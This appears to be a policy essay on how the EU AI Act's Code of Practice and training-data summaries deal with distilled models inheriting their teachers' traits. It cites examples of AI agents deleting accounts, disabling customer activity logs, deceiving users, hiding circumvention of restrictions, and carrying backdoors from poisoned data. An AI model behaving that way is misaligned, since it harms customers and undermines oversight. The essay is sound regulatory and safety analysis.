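An appendix lists the propensities that C must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. They include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", and collusion with other AI models. The list is open-ended and covers nearly every harmful trait in the experiments. The agent's deletion of accounts it could have suspended would count as misalignment with human intent, and a bias against customers with foreign names is clearly discriminatory.

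But C has to assess systemic risks, and a propensity is only one possible source of them. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale. C must always analyse four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The definition of loss of control mentions misalignment and deception, so C can't reasonably leave those out of its tests. C has more discretion over the bias against foreign names, because it could conclude that this bias isn't systemic, even though non-discrimination is among the examples it must draw on when compiling its list of risks.

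The next step is to gather information that isn't tied to one model. The suggested methods include reviewing training data, "e.g. for indications of data poisoning or tampering". But a teacher model can pass on a trait without anyone deliberately poisoning or tampering with the data, so a reviewer who searched the two trillion tokens for signs of an attack might correctly report none and still miss the trait.

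A literature review, another of the suggested methods, would be more useful. It would turn up the work of Cloud and colleagues, which is also covered in the kind of incident database that the chapter suggests consulting. OECD's *AI Models Can Subliminally Transmit Biases and Unsafe Behaviors During Training* (2026), an entry in a monitor whose contents are not official OECD views, describes the transfer as a credible risk of harm. C must use what it learns from such sources when it designs its evaluations. This requirement is the closest the chapter comes to a duty to test a distilled student for its teacher's traits. The duty is an inference, though, and C could reply that it had read the research and judged hidden transfer unlikely because its student started from different weights.

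The evaluation requirements are demanding. C must test the student's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are what the model's setup lets it do, such as use tools. The "and/or" gives C some room to neglect propensities. However, C must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, which suits inherited traits because nobody planned them. It must also test the student under conditions that match its expected use, which would have given testers a better chance of detecting the Qwen student's preference for wolves.

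For a full assessment, C's testers must have enough access, time and computing power. Their access must include, where appropriate, the model's activations, its raw output probabilities, the relevant training data and earlier evaluation results. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and methods. With this access, the testers could repeat most of what the researchers did with small open models, but they would first need to suspect a particular habit.

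### Risk tiers, filtering and reports

C then decides whether each risk is acceptable, using risk tiers that it must define in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they "may additionally" take propensities into account. In an example for cyberattacks from an earlier version of METR's template, a model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A student that manages only four-hour challenges is below this tier, even if it attacks other computers on its own initiative.

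The propensity still has some effect on C's decision, because C must consider all its test results and add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. But a judgement is easier to dispute than a fixed threshold. If C's testers find that the student deceives users slightly more often than expected, the student's tier need not change, and C has to decide for itself how much the finding matters. A tier that combined a capability with a measured rate of misbehaviour would suit a distilled model better. The chapter allows such tiers but doesn't require them.

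If C finds a problem, it must apply suitable safety measures. The chapter's first example is filtering training data that might cause undesirable propensities, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are written-out reasoning steps that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. This example suits distillation because developers often train students on a teacher's reasoning, and a student that learns to write misleading explanations becomes harder to supervise. Filtering can remove such traces where someone can recognise them, but it can't remove a hidden signal like the one in the owl-loving teacher's numbers. For a hidden signal, C would have to retrain the student, change its behaviour in some other way, or restrict its use.

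The student's Model Report must describe its training method and data, and how these differ from those of C's other models. The leading model's report must describe how C has used that model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". So the AI Office should be able to learn from both reports that C distilled the student from the leading model. But neither report has to state which of the leading model's known faults C looked for in the student.

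C's report on the leading model must describe, in general terms, how C plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must also describe how "future versions and more advanced models" may differ in capabilities and propensities. A cheaper, weaker student is not a more advanced model, so C has to mention it here only if it counts as a future version. C can write a single report for several models if the safety measures for one make no sense without reference to another. This would suit a teacher and its student, but C does not have to do it.

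### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Testing each of several related models from scratch would repeat a lot of work, so Appendix 2 of the chapter offers a shortcut for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. C applies the shortcut separately to each systemic risk, so its student might qualify when C assesses the risk of cyberattacks but not for loss of control.

C first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

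1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. C has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for any model that C developed itself.
3. C has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

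Then C compares the student with the reference model. The student qualifies if it also meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the student's risks, C doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. The student scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. C may disregard a small gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
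3. C knows of no difference between the models, including in propensities, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

If the student qualifies, C doesn't need to have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release, or to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the student's Model Report. If the student qualifies for every risk C has identified, C can also skip the six-monthly report updates it would otherwise have to make for its most capable models. C must still run its own evaluations, apply safety measures, monitor the student after release and write the report, which must explain how both models meet the conditions.

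A teacher released in spring 2025 meets the first condition for a reference model by its age alone, even if nobody has ever assessed it under the chapter. The third condition is then the only safeguard, and it depends on what C already knows.

A company that bought text from a teacher model through an API can rarely use that teacher as a reference model. Under the chapter, a signatory automatically counts as having enough insight into another company's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. The wording doesn't quite rule out other ways of showing enough insight, but the company would have to make up for missing information with a wide safety margin. Published weights alone wouldn't be enough, since a full assessment may also require the training data and details of the safeguards.

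Even an in-house teacher may not qualify as a reference model if the developer doesn't plan to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Axios doesn't report that any other model was trained on that data. If one was, the unreleased model could serve as its reference model only after a full assessment and a Model Report, which the chapter requires before a model goes on the market. A developer has little reason to write a Model Report for a teacher it never plans to release.

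However, the reference model doesn't have to be the teacher. C could distil a student from an unreleased model and compare it with an older model that is already on sale. The student might score lower than the older model on every benchmark, yet its habits would come from the unreleased model, which isn't in the comparison. If C knows of a worrying habit in the teacher, it has reasonable grounds to suspect the student too and should not qualify for the shortcut. But C may have no such grounds if it never examined the teacher closely.

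### How an undiscovered fault gets through

Suppose C's leading model has a fault that nobody has noticed. In about one in 2,000 long jobs, when it runs into an obstacle, it switches off the customer's activity log and carries on. Before release, C and its outside testers ran 1,000 such jobs. The chance that the fault never appeared in any of them is

(1 − 1/2000)^1000 ≈ 0.61

So the leading model probably passed its assessment, and C can use it as a reference model. If the student has inherited the fault, both models switch off the log equally often, so their propensities don't differ, and C knows of no difference. The student is also weaker, with lower scores, and C foresees no new kind of harm, so the student qualifies.

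In one sense, this is the right result, since the student is no worse than a model that C already sells. But under the shortcut C may skip a round of outside testing that might have exposed the fault in both models. If C's own staff run 1,000 jobs on the student, the chance that nobody has seen the fault in either model falls to about 37%. If outside testers ran another 1,000, it would fall to about 22%.

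The student's low price makes the fault more serious. If customers run 10,000 long jobs a day on the leading model and 200,000 on the student, the leading model switches off about five logs a day and the student about 100. The chapter lists the number of users and the ease of running many copies among the sources of systemic risk, so C should consider whether much wider use is a difference that increases the risk. It would be hard to argue that it never is, but the appendix doesn't list the number of users among the characteristics to compare.

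The benchmark condition offers less protection than it seems to. It works for tests of dangerous abilities, where a higher score means more risk. On an honesty test, a higher score is usually better, so a less honest student would meet the condition if it were read literally. C would have to reverse the scale for the condition to make sense there.

Small changes can also hide in the margin of error. Suppose C tests both models on 500 cases, and the leading model misbehaves in 2% of them and the student in 3.5%. The standard error of the difference is

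√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.035 × 0.965 / 500) ≈ 0.010

or about one percentage point. By the usual statistical test, a difference of 1.5 points could be chance. If C then distilled a second student from the first and used the first as the reference model, another rise of the same size could pass as well. It isn't clear whether this is allowed. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a student that relied on the shortcut has skipped parts of it.

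C can best protect itself by treating tests of the student as further tests of the teacher. If open-ended testing shows that the student switches off logs, C has reasonable grounds to retest the teacher, which may then stop being a safe reference. C may also learn of the fault later from customers, outside researchers or the incident reports that the chapter requires.

If the leading model loses its status, C has six months to find another reference model for the student or complete everything it skipped. Finding a replacement shouldn't be easy. An older model without the fault might score higher on benchmarks, but C now has good reason to believe that the student has the fault, so the student doesn't meet the third condition.

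Six months is a long time for a student model with 100 incidents a day, but other parts of the chapter prevent C from simply waiting. C may continue to offer a model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also update the Model Report within a reasonable time once something seriously undermines its earlier reasoning, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. The chapter defines a similar model as one that the company assumes has similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. C's student may be too weak to fit this definition, but any model that qualifies through the shortcut still counts as similar.

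### What developers have published

Among the reports AI companies published in 2026, Anthropic's come closest to describing this problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company used heavily to generate data and write code. It considers six ways the model's own actions could lead to serious harm, including by poisoning the training data of its successors.

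This scenario is about a model that sabotages the data. Anthropic explicitly excludes the ordinary case, in which later models train on a wide range of Mythos Preview's outputs, although it says this technique is "known to often transfer propensities from Mythos Preview to future models". It thinks the people who align those models will probably take the transfer into account, so the problem belongs in their assessments. That division of work is fair if someone does assess the transfer later. But it means that, in its report on the teacher model, Anthropic accepts that traits are inherited without measuring the effect.

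Anthropic's evidence against deliberate poisoning also shows how much it could learn about accidental inheritance. It runs automatic filters over "much, but not all" of its training data and checks samples by hand. It expects these checks to catch most attempts to add blatantly harmful text, but rates them as only a weak safeguard. It usually reviews data less strictly when the data is used to train automated monitors, which check other models for misbehaviour. Small distilled models suit this job because they are cheap to run, so a monitor could inherit its teacher's blind spot and fail to report the same misbehaviour.

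The company recognises that examples that look harmless individually can together teach a model a bad habit. It calls this proxy misalignment and cites the difficulty of balancing refusals, since too many examples of one kind can make a model refuse too much or too little. It considers such faults less severe than a consistent hidden goal, at least at current levels of capability. Number lists from a misaligned teacher would be a more extreme case of proxy misalignment.

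Anthropic also argues that because its earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals in wide use, a new model from a similar process probably has none either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than earlier ones. The reasoning resembles the Code's shortcut and has the same weakness, since a fault that nobody noticed in the earlier models is no less likely to be in the new one. Likewise, a distilled student's close relationship to its teacher is a reason to trust the student only as far as someone has tested the teacher.

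In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assumed that the model might have rare faults that appeared only in situations the company hadn't tested. It expected backdoors from poisoned data to be especially hard to catch. Anthropic also reported training the model on some model-generated data concerning behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The report doesn't describe a test of what else the model had learned from that data.

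Anthropic still relied partly on comparisons with other models later in the year. In June, it chose cyber safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 similar to those of two models that were more capable than Sonnet 5 but much less capable than Anthropic's strongest model. This resembles the benchmark condition in the Code, and it makes sense for misuse because a weaker model gives an attacker less help. C would learn much less from such a comparison about a student's own habits. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that by November Anthropic was presenting alignment risk as a "delta", a change from earlier assessments.

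Earlier assessments can turn out to be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic went back and raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low, because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models. In September, Anthropic made the same change for alignment risk in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Neither change would have made a model unacceptable under the Code, but a developer that judges a student by comparison with its teacher has to reopen the student's assessment each time it revises the teacher's.

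No developer seems to have published a test of a distilled student for each of its teacher's known faults. C could run such a test more easily than anyone else. It could measure each fault in the leading model, in the student, and in a control student trained without the leading model's text. If that text seemed to be the source of a fault, C could train another student on text from a corrected version of the leading model and see whether the fault disappeared.

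This would work well for common faults, such as the destructive habit that Dang and colleagues found in a third of episodes, but finding rare ones would mean checking far more completions. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about getting round restrictions, or tried to hide it, in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%). If a student inherited the habit at that rate, C would have to check about 1.5 million of the student's completions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

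## What developers must disclose about the teacher

An outsider who wants to test a student model for its teacher's faults first has to find out which model was the teacher. The AI Act requires developers to write a public training summary and confidential technical documentation, either of which might identify the teacher.

Only providers of general-purpose models must provide these documents. The furniture shop isn't a provider, so it doesn't have to tell anyone which model wrote its 50,000 replies. Company B, which trained a new model partly on a stronger model's text, must publish a summary by the day it releases the new model in the EU.

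### The fields that can name a teacher

Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They describe the model and the amount of training data in Section 1, list the data sources in Section 2, and explain in Section 3 how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment.

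A developer may have to name another model in two places. If its model modifies a general-purpose model already on the EU market, it names the original in Section 1.2, under "Model dependencies", and links to the original's summary if there is one. In Section 2.5, it states whether it has created or commissioned synthetic data to train its model directly on another model's outputs. The European Commission gives distillation and alignment through AI feedback as examples. A developer that has done so also names the general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and links to their summaries where available.

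For any other teacher, such as the developer's own unreleased model, the developer only has to give "information". If the developer knows what the teacher was trained on, this includes a general description of that data, but only as far as outsiders may need it to exercise their rights or the Commission needs it to prevent circumvention. Without such a rule, a developer could train an unreleased teacher on pirated novels, train the public student on the teacher's outputs, and never mention the novels.

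These two fields can show whether the student and teacher share their starting weights, the most important fact about hidden inheritance. If a developer enters the same model in both, the student learned from the model it was built on, and hidden traits could have passed easily. A reader could also follow the link to the teacher's summary and check whether both models descend from the same original.

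However, the teacher's name may not reveal the trait. A summary for the owl-loving student could correctly name GPT-4.1 nano as the teacher but omit the instruction to love owls, because Section 2.5 has no field for the teacher's instructions.

Section 2.5 also excludes models that only clean or enrich data, for example by writing descriptions of images. Yet a student trained on those descriptions learns from another model's text, including any prejudice in how it describes people.

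### What the summary is for

The European Commission gives five reasons for requiring the summary:

- Copyright holders and owners of other intellectual property can find out what a developer used and enforce their rights.
- People can more easily exercise their data protection rights, and perhaps their rights as consumers.
- Companies that build products on the model can judge how diverse its training data is and guard against discrimination.
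- Researchers can study the model's limitations and the possible harms associated with its data.
- Markets can become more transparent and competitive.

The Commission mentions distillation only under the last of these. It thinks information about which models helped train other models may show companies how others have used their models and help users avoid being locked in to one supplier.

None of the five aims is about a model's behaviour as such. The aims about discrimination and research come closest, and a researcher looking for a teacher's prejudice against customers with foreign names could reasonably cite both. But they deal with risks that someone can recognise from a description of the data, and a list of numbers from a misaligned teacher would raise no concern under either.

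The choice of aims also limits what a developer must disclose about an unreleased teacher. The description need only include what is necessary to protect people's rights or prevent circumvention, and no right in EU law obviously covers a teacher's behavioural tendencies. A developer that knew its unreleased teacher tended to delete files could describe the teacher's training data and omit that tendency.

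An early outline of the form came slightly closer to covering behaviour. The European AI Office's January 2025 slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), proposed that developers describe any content they considered "unwanted" and the measures they took to remove it. Those measures would have included any filter against deceptive or reckless replies from a teacher. The corresponding section of the final form covers only content that is illegal under EU law, so a developer would mention such a filter only in an optional comment.

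### Four routes from teacher to student

A fifth of Company B's training text, two trillion tokens, came from its teacher. B might have generated that text itself, downloaded it, bought it or collected it from websites. The student would learn the same habits in each case, but B's summary would differ depending on how B got the text.

| How the text reached B | Where B reports it | What the summary must reveal about its origin |
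|---|---|---|
| B generated it, or hired someone to | Section 2.5 | The teacher's name, if the teacher is on the market |
| B downloaded a free public dataset | Section 2.1 | The dataset's name and a link, if the dataset is large |
| B bought a ready-made private dataset | Section 2.2.2 | The dataset's name, if it is publicly known |
| B collected it from websites | Section 2.3 | The domains that supplied the most content |

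Text made to order includes text that B buys through an API, because B sends the questions and has the teacher write the answers. It also includes text that a contractor generates on B's behalf. In Section 1.2 of the form, "on the market" means the EU market, but the form doesn't specify whether it means the same in Section 2.5. B could therefore argue that it has to give only "information" about a teacher sold just in the United States or China, and not its name.

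**Public datasets.** B must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used for training. If B used five trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. B can cover smaller datasets with a general description, which "could include" the fact that they contain synthetic data. The number lists that made students prefer owls came to roughly a million tokens by the earlier estimate, so B would not have to name a dataset of that size. If B names a dataset, readers can look for the teacher on the dataset's page, but the dataset's creator may not have recorded it.

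If B obtains a ready-made private dataset that isn't publicly known, it has to describe only the dataset's type, languages and general nature (one of the Commission's examples is "synthetic data"). If B licenses the dataset from someone who holds the rights to it, Section 2.2.1 applies, and B has to state only whether the data is text, images, audio or video. The line between a commissioned dataset and a ready-made one is vague. If a data company sells the same two million chatbot conversations to ten developers, it arguably hasn't created them on behalf of any of the ten, so none of the developers has to name the chatbot.

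**Websites.** B lists the top 10% of the domains it crawled, by amount of content. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. B must also describe the types of website, and one of the Commission's examples is a synthetic data library. But most chatbot text online is on ordinary pages, mixed with text that people wrote. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which the Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. DeepSeek also said it had noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek volunteered this information, which the form has no field for.

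Chat logs are another possible source. When a developer trains a new model on users' conversations with an older one, the logs may include the older model's replies as well as the users' questions. The developer reports these logs as user data in Section 2.4. There it describes the product that collected them but doesn't have to identify the model that generated the replies.

### Amounts, links and gaps

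A developer doesn't have to disclose how much of its data is synthetic. For text, it ticks one of three boxes for the total from all sources: less than a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. B would tick the same box whether the teacher wrote a fifth of its text or a thousandth. Maynard complains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a developer reports whether it used a type of source but never how much of its data came from it.

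In its January 2025 outline, the AI Office planned to ask developers how much synthetic data they had produced themselves and how many of the datasets they had obtained from others were synthetic. The Commission dropped both questions. Their omission matters most for visible habits, which a student model is likely to learn more thoroughly the more of the teacher's text it is trained on. The amount of text is a poor guide to hidden traits, and a reader would learn more about those from the teacher's exact version.

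A student may have a teacher that itself had a teacher. Nobody has to describe the whole chain in one document, so a reader must follow the links from summary to summary, and any of several gaps can end the search:

- If the teacher is an older model, its summary may not appear until August 2027. Even then, the developer may leave out information that is no longer available or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as it explains the gap.
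- If the teacher is unreleased, it has no summary.
- If the teacher is a lightly modified version of another company's model, whoever modified it is normally not a provider and has nothing to publish.

A company might also withdraw an old teacher before its summary is due in August 2027. It may then never publish one, though the teacher's students could stay in use for years. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes a notice on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, in which the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion said they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1. One reason they gave was to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act.

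The rules on versions create a different problem for Company C, which distilled its own leading model into a smaller one. If the two count as versions of one model and their summaries would be identical, a single summary can cover both. If the summaries would differ, C can limit the student's to the additional training data and link to the original. C must still report the synthetic data, but a shared summary might not reveal which version was the teacher. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for using one document for whole families of models that it trained in significantly different ways.

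Summaries can also go out of date. A developer that trains its model on more data after release updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change. The 145 short plans that made an agent destructive would hardly seem significant to a developer focused on copyright, so a model could behave differently for months before its summary listed a new teacher.

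### What developers have written

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four training summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By 7 August, days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three work, had found 39. The lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 in early December, along with 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but apparently don't.

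OpenAI names some of GPT-5.2's teachers in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The model went on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of the summary is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. In Section 2.5, OpenAI states that it generated synthetic data with its own models, "including GPT-5, o-series models, and GPT-4 family models", but it doesn't link to their summaries. The GPT-4 family includes GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues had already used by July 2025, so summaries for those two models aren't due until August 2027.

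These names help but aren't exact. A reader who knew of a fault in GPT-4.1 would have reason to look for it in GPT-5.2, but couldn't be sure that GPT-4.1 was among the teachers. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This suggests that it started from different weights than its teachers, which would make hidden inheritance less likely.

OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", none of which it names. If any of the third-party models were general-purpose models on the market, OpenAI should have named them in the summary. OpenAI says it may use these models to generate examples for safety training, among other things, so GPT-5.2 may have learned when to refuse requests partly from an unnamed model.

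Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 doesn't name any teachers. Where the form calls for the names of marketed models, Anthropic writes that the synthetic data came from speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models, including some Anthropic models "not available on the market". On a plain reading of the form, giving only the kinds of model is not enough. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the summary doesn't list the models that generated synthetic data, and gives it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness overall. Anthropic accepts that Claude Mythos Preview often passes on its propensities through synthetic data, but a reader of the Opus 5 summary can't tell whether Mythos Preview was one of the teachers.

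The Swiss National AI Institute, an open developer, also left this section nearly empty for its model Apertus 1.5. Section 2.5 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) contains only a tick next to "Yes", with no models named. But the institute lists its large public datasets by name, with a link and a short description for each, and plans to publish all the datasets it has processed. An outsider could search those datasets for a teacher's text, which is impossible with the training data of GPT-5.2 or Opus 5. However, one image dataset contains new captions for an older collection, and the institute doesn't specify who or what wrote them.

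Developers also cause confusion when they fill in the form incorrectly. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Hugging Face's summary for its small model SmolLM3 left out the field for marketed teachers and put the information in the field for unmarketed ones. The summary also didn't describe the earlier model that SmolLM3 was based on, and the researchers weren't sure whether the law required it to. The summary for the Polish model Bielik describes it as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and received full marks for the section on synthetic data.

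In the lab's tracker, only six summaries have an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers. The summaries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a C or C+. The lab finds vague wording throughout, including in the form's specific fields for synthetic data. It also cites a report by news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether developers comply.

### The confidential documentation

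The technical documentation should contain more about the teacher than the public summary does. Annex XI of the Act requires it to record where the training data came from, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The Code of Practice turns the Annex XI list into a Model Documentation Form, in which signatories also describe the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. An unreleased teacher that the public summary does not name should therefore appear in this form.

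The requirement to record how a provider looked for biases is more relevant to inherited traits than anything in the public summary. It would cover a prejudice against customers with foreign names. It is much less suited to a tendency to delete files or deceive users, since neither is a bias in the usual sense. It also doesn't require the provider to test the teacher.

Under the Code's first transparency commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the AI Office receives this documentation on request. National authorities can get it only through the AI Office, and only when they strictly need it for their supervision, for example to assess a high-risk product built on the model. Companies that build products on the model receive a selection of the information, while researchers and the public receive none of it.

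If B releases its student as open source, letting anyone use, change and share it, B doesn't have to prepare this documentation unless the student has systemic risk. The Act then requires B to identify the teacher only in the training summary, and only if B created the text specifically to train the student. If B bought the same text as a ready-made dataset, it doesn't have to name the teacher anywhere.

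Most open models are on Hugging Face, where Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied how developers respond to the Act. They searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where owners describe their models, datasets and apps, and found 1,394 (0.033%) that mention the Act. On 1,129 of these, the owner claims to comply or assigns responsibility to someone, often the user. Few explain how they comply. Nine owners argue that the Act doesn't apply to them, including one who treats the Commission's indicative 10^23 FLOP threshold as if it were part of the Act.

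This is weak evidence of non-compliance, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues partly recognise. They counted only explicit mentions of the Act, and a developer can meet its duties without mentioning it. Many of the cards also describe small fine-tuned models whose owners, like the furniture shop, have no duties under Chapter V. The study shows that someone who downloads a model from the platform will rarely learn from its card what the Act requires of the owner.

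Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many owners rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. In an earlier study they cite, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card. They suggest that Hugging Face automatically check whether a repository needs compliance documents and offer templates for them. The templates could include a field for the teacher model, even for models below the one-third threshold, though they don't propose this.

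### How much each side wants disclosed

The AI Office's slides summarise about 430 responses to its 2024 consultation. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted developers to list every work they had used. For synthetic data, they also wanted information about the model that generated it and the standards used to clean it. Developers opposed disclosing individual works, the exact mix of sources and details of how they process data, and wanted regulators to interpret trade secrets broadly. They argued that too much detail could expose security weaknesses or take away their competitive advantage.

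Open Future (2024), a European think tank, accepted that some information should stay secret but argued that trade secrets shouldn't be a "blanket justification" for withholding the rest. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, it objects that the final form "significantly dilutes" transparency compared with its own proposal, partly because developers can give broad ranges instead of precise figures. Blankvoort and colleagues ask developers to follow the form exactly and to state clearly when a field doesn't apply, which would make it harder to leave Section 2.5 half empty.

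Neither side was arguing about inherited behaviour. Rightsholders care about synthetic data mainly because a teacher may have learned from their works. Knowing which model was the teacher helps in tracing both those works and inherited behaviour, but rightsholders have no particular reason to ask what instructions the teacher had or which weights the student started from.

Nobody in this debate seems to have proposed a full record of a model's lineage. The closest ideas come from outside the debate. Williams and colleagues suggest records like those in EU food law, and Dang and colleagues advise treating a model's distillation history as part of its safety record. To help trace hidden traits, a lineage record would have to include each teacher's exact version, the instructions it was following, and the student's starting weights. It should also show whether the student learned from the teacher's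 text alone or from its full probabilities, which may pass on a trait with far less data.

Developers would probably object that this reveals trade secrets. The European AI Office described its approach as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", and by that standard the objection is only partly convincing. The names of the teacher and the original model are ingredients, and developers already have to publish them when those models are on the market. The teacher's instructions and the method for selecting its replies are closer to a recipe, so a developer could give them to the AI Office in confidence.

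Unreleased teachers are harder to disclose, because naming one may reveal a company's plans. A developer could give each one a permanent code name, so that outsiders could at least see when two students had the same teacher. If one student turned out to have a dangerous trait, outsiders would know to test the other for it.

Some developers may have another reason to keep a teacher's name secret. If a company trained its student on a competitor's outputs in breach of the competitor's terms of service, answering Section 2.5 truthfully would publicly reveal the breach.

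## Chinese developers accused of distilling American models

In 2026, American AI companies and US security agencies accused several Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs in breach of the terms of use. The accusers are mainly concerned with trade and national security, which the AI Act wasn't written to protect. But a developer that offers a model trained this way in the EU still has to disclose where the model's training text came from.

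### What the Americans allege

Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign in a letter in June. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

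| Developer | Alleged amount | Alleged teachers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | Claude | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges | Claude | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | Claude | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges | Claude | Freifeld |
| StepFun | no figure | Claude and GPT models | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Z.AI | billions of tokens | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | NSA, CISA and FBI |

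Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that AI companies have had mixed success at detecting and preventing misuse and must weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

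The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". The published amounts don't show whether this is true. If each exchange gave Alibaba 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run. But a developer would probably use such text in later stages of training, where a small amount can have a large effect. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including engineering and model design.

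Parts of the advisory are questionable. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but the agencies say DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to train on its outputs.

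The evidence against Moonshot has grown since the summer. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and a White House official soon accused it of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence. In September, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the allegation. OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026,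 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### What the Chinese side admits

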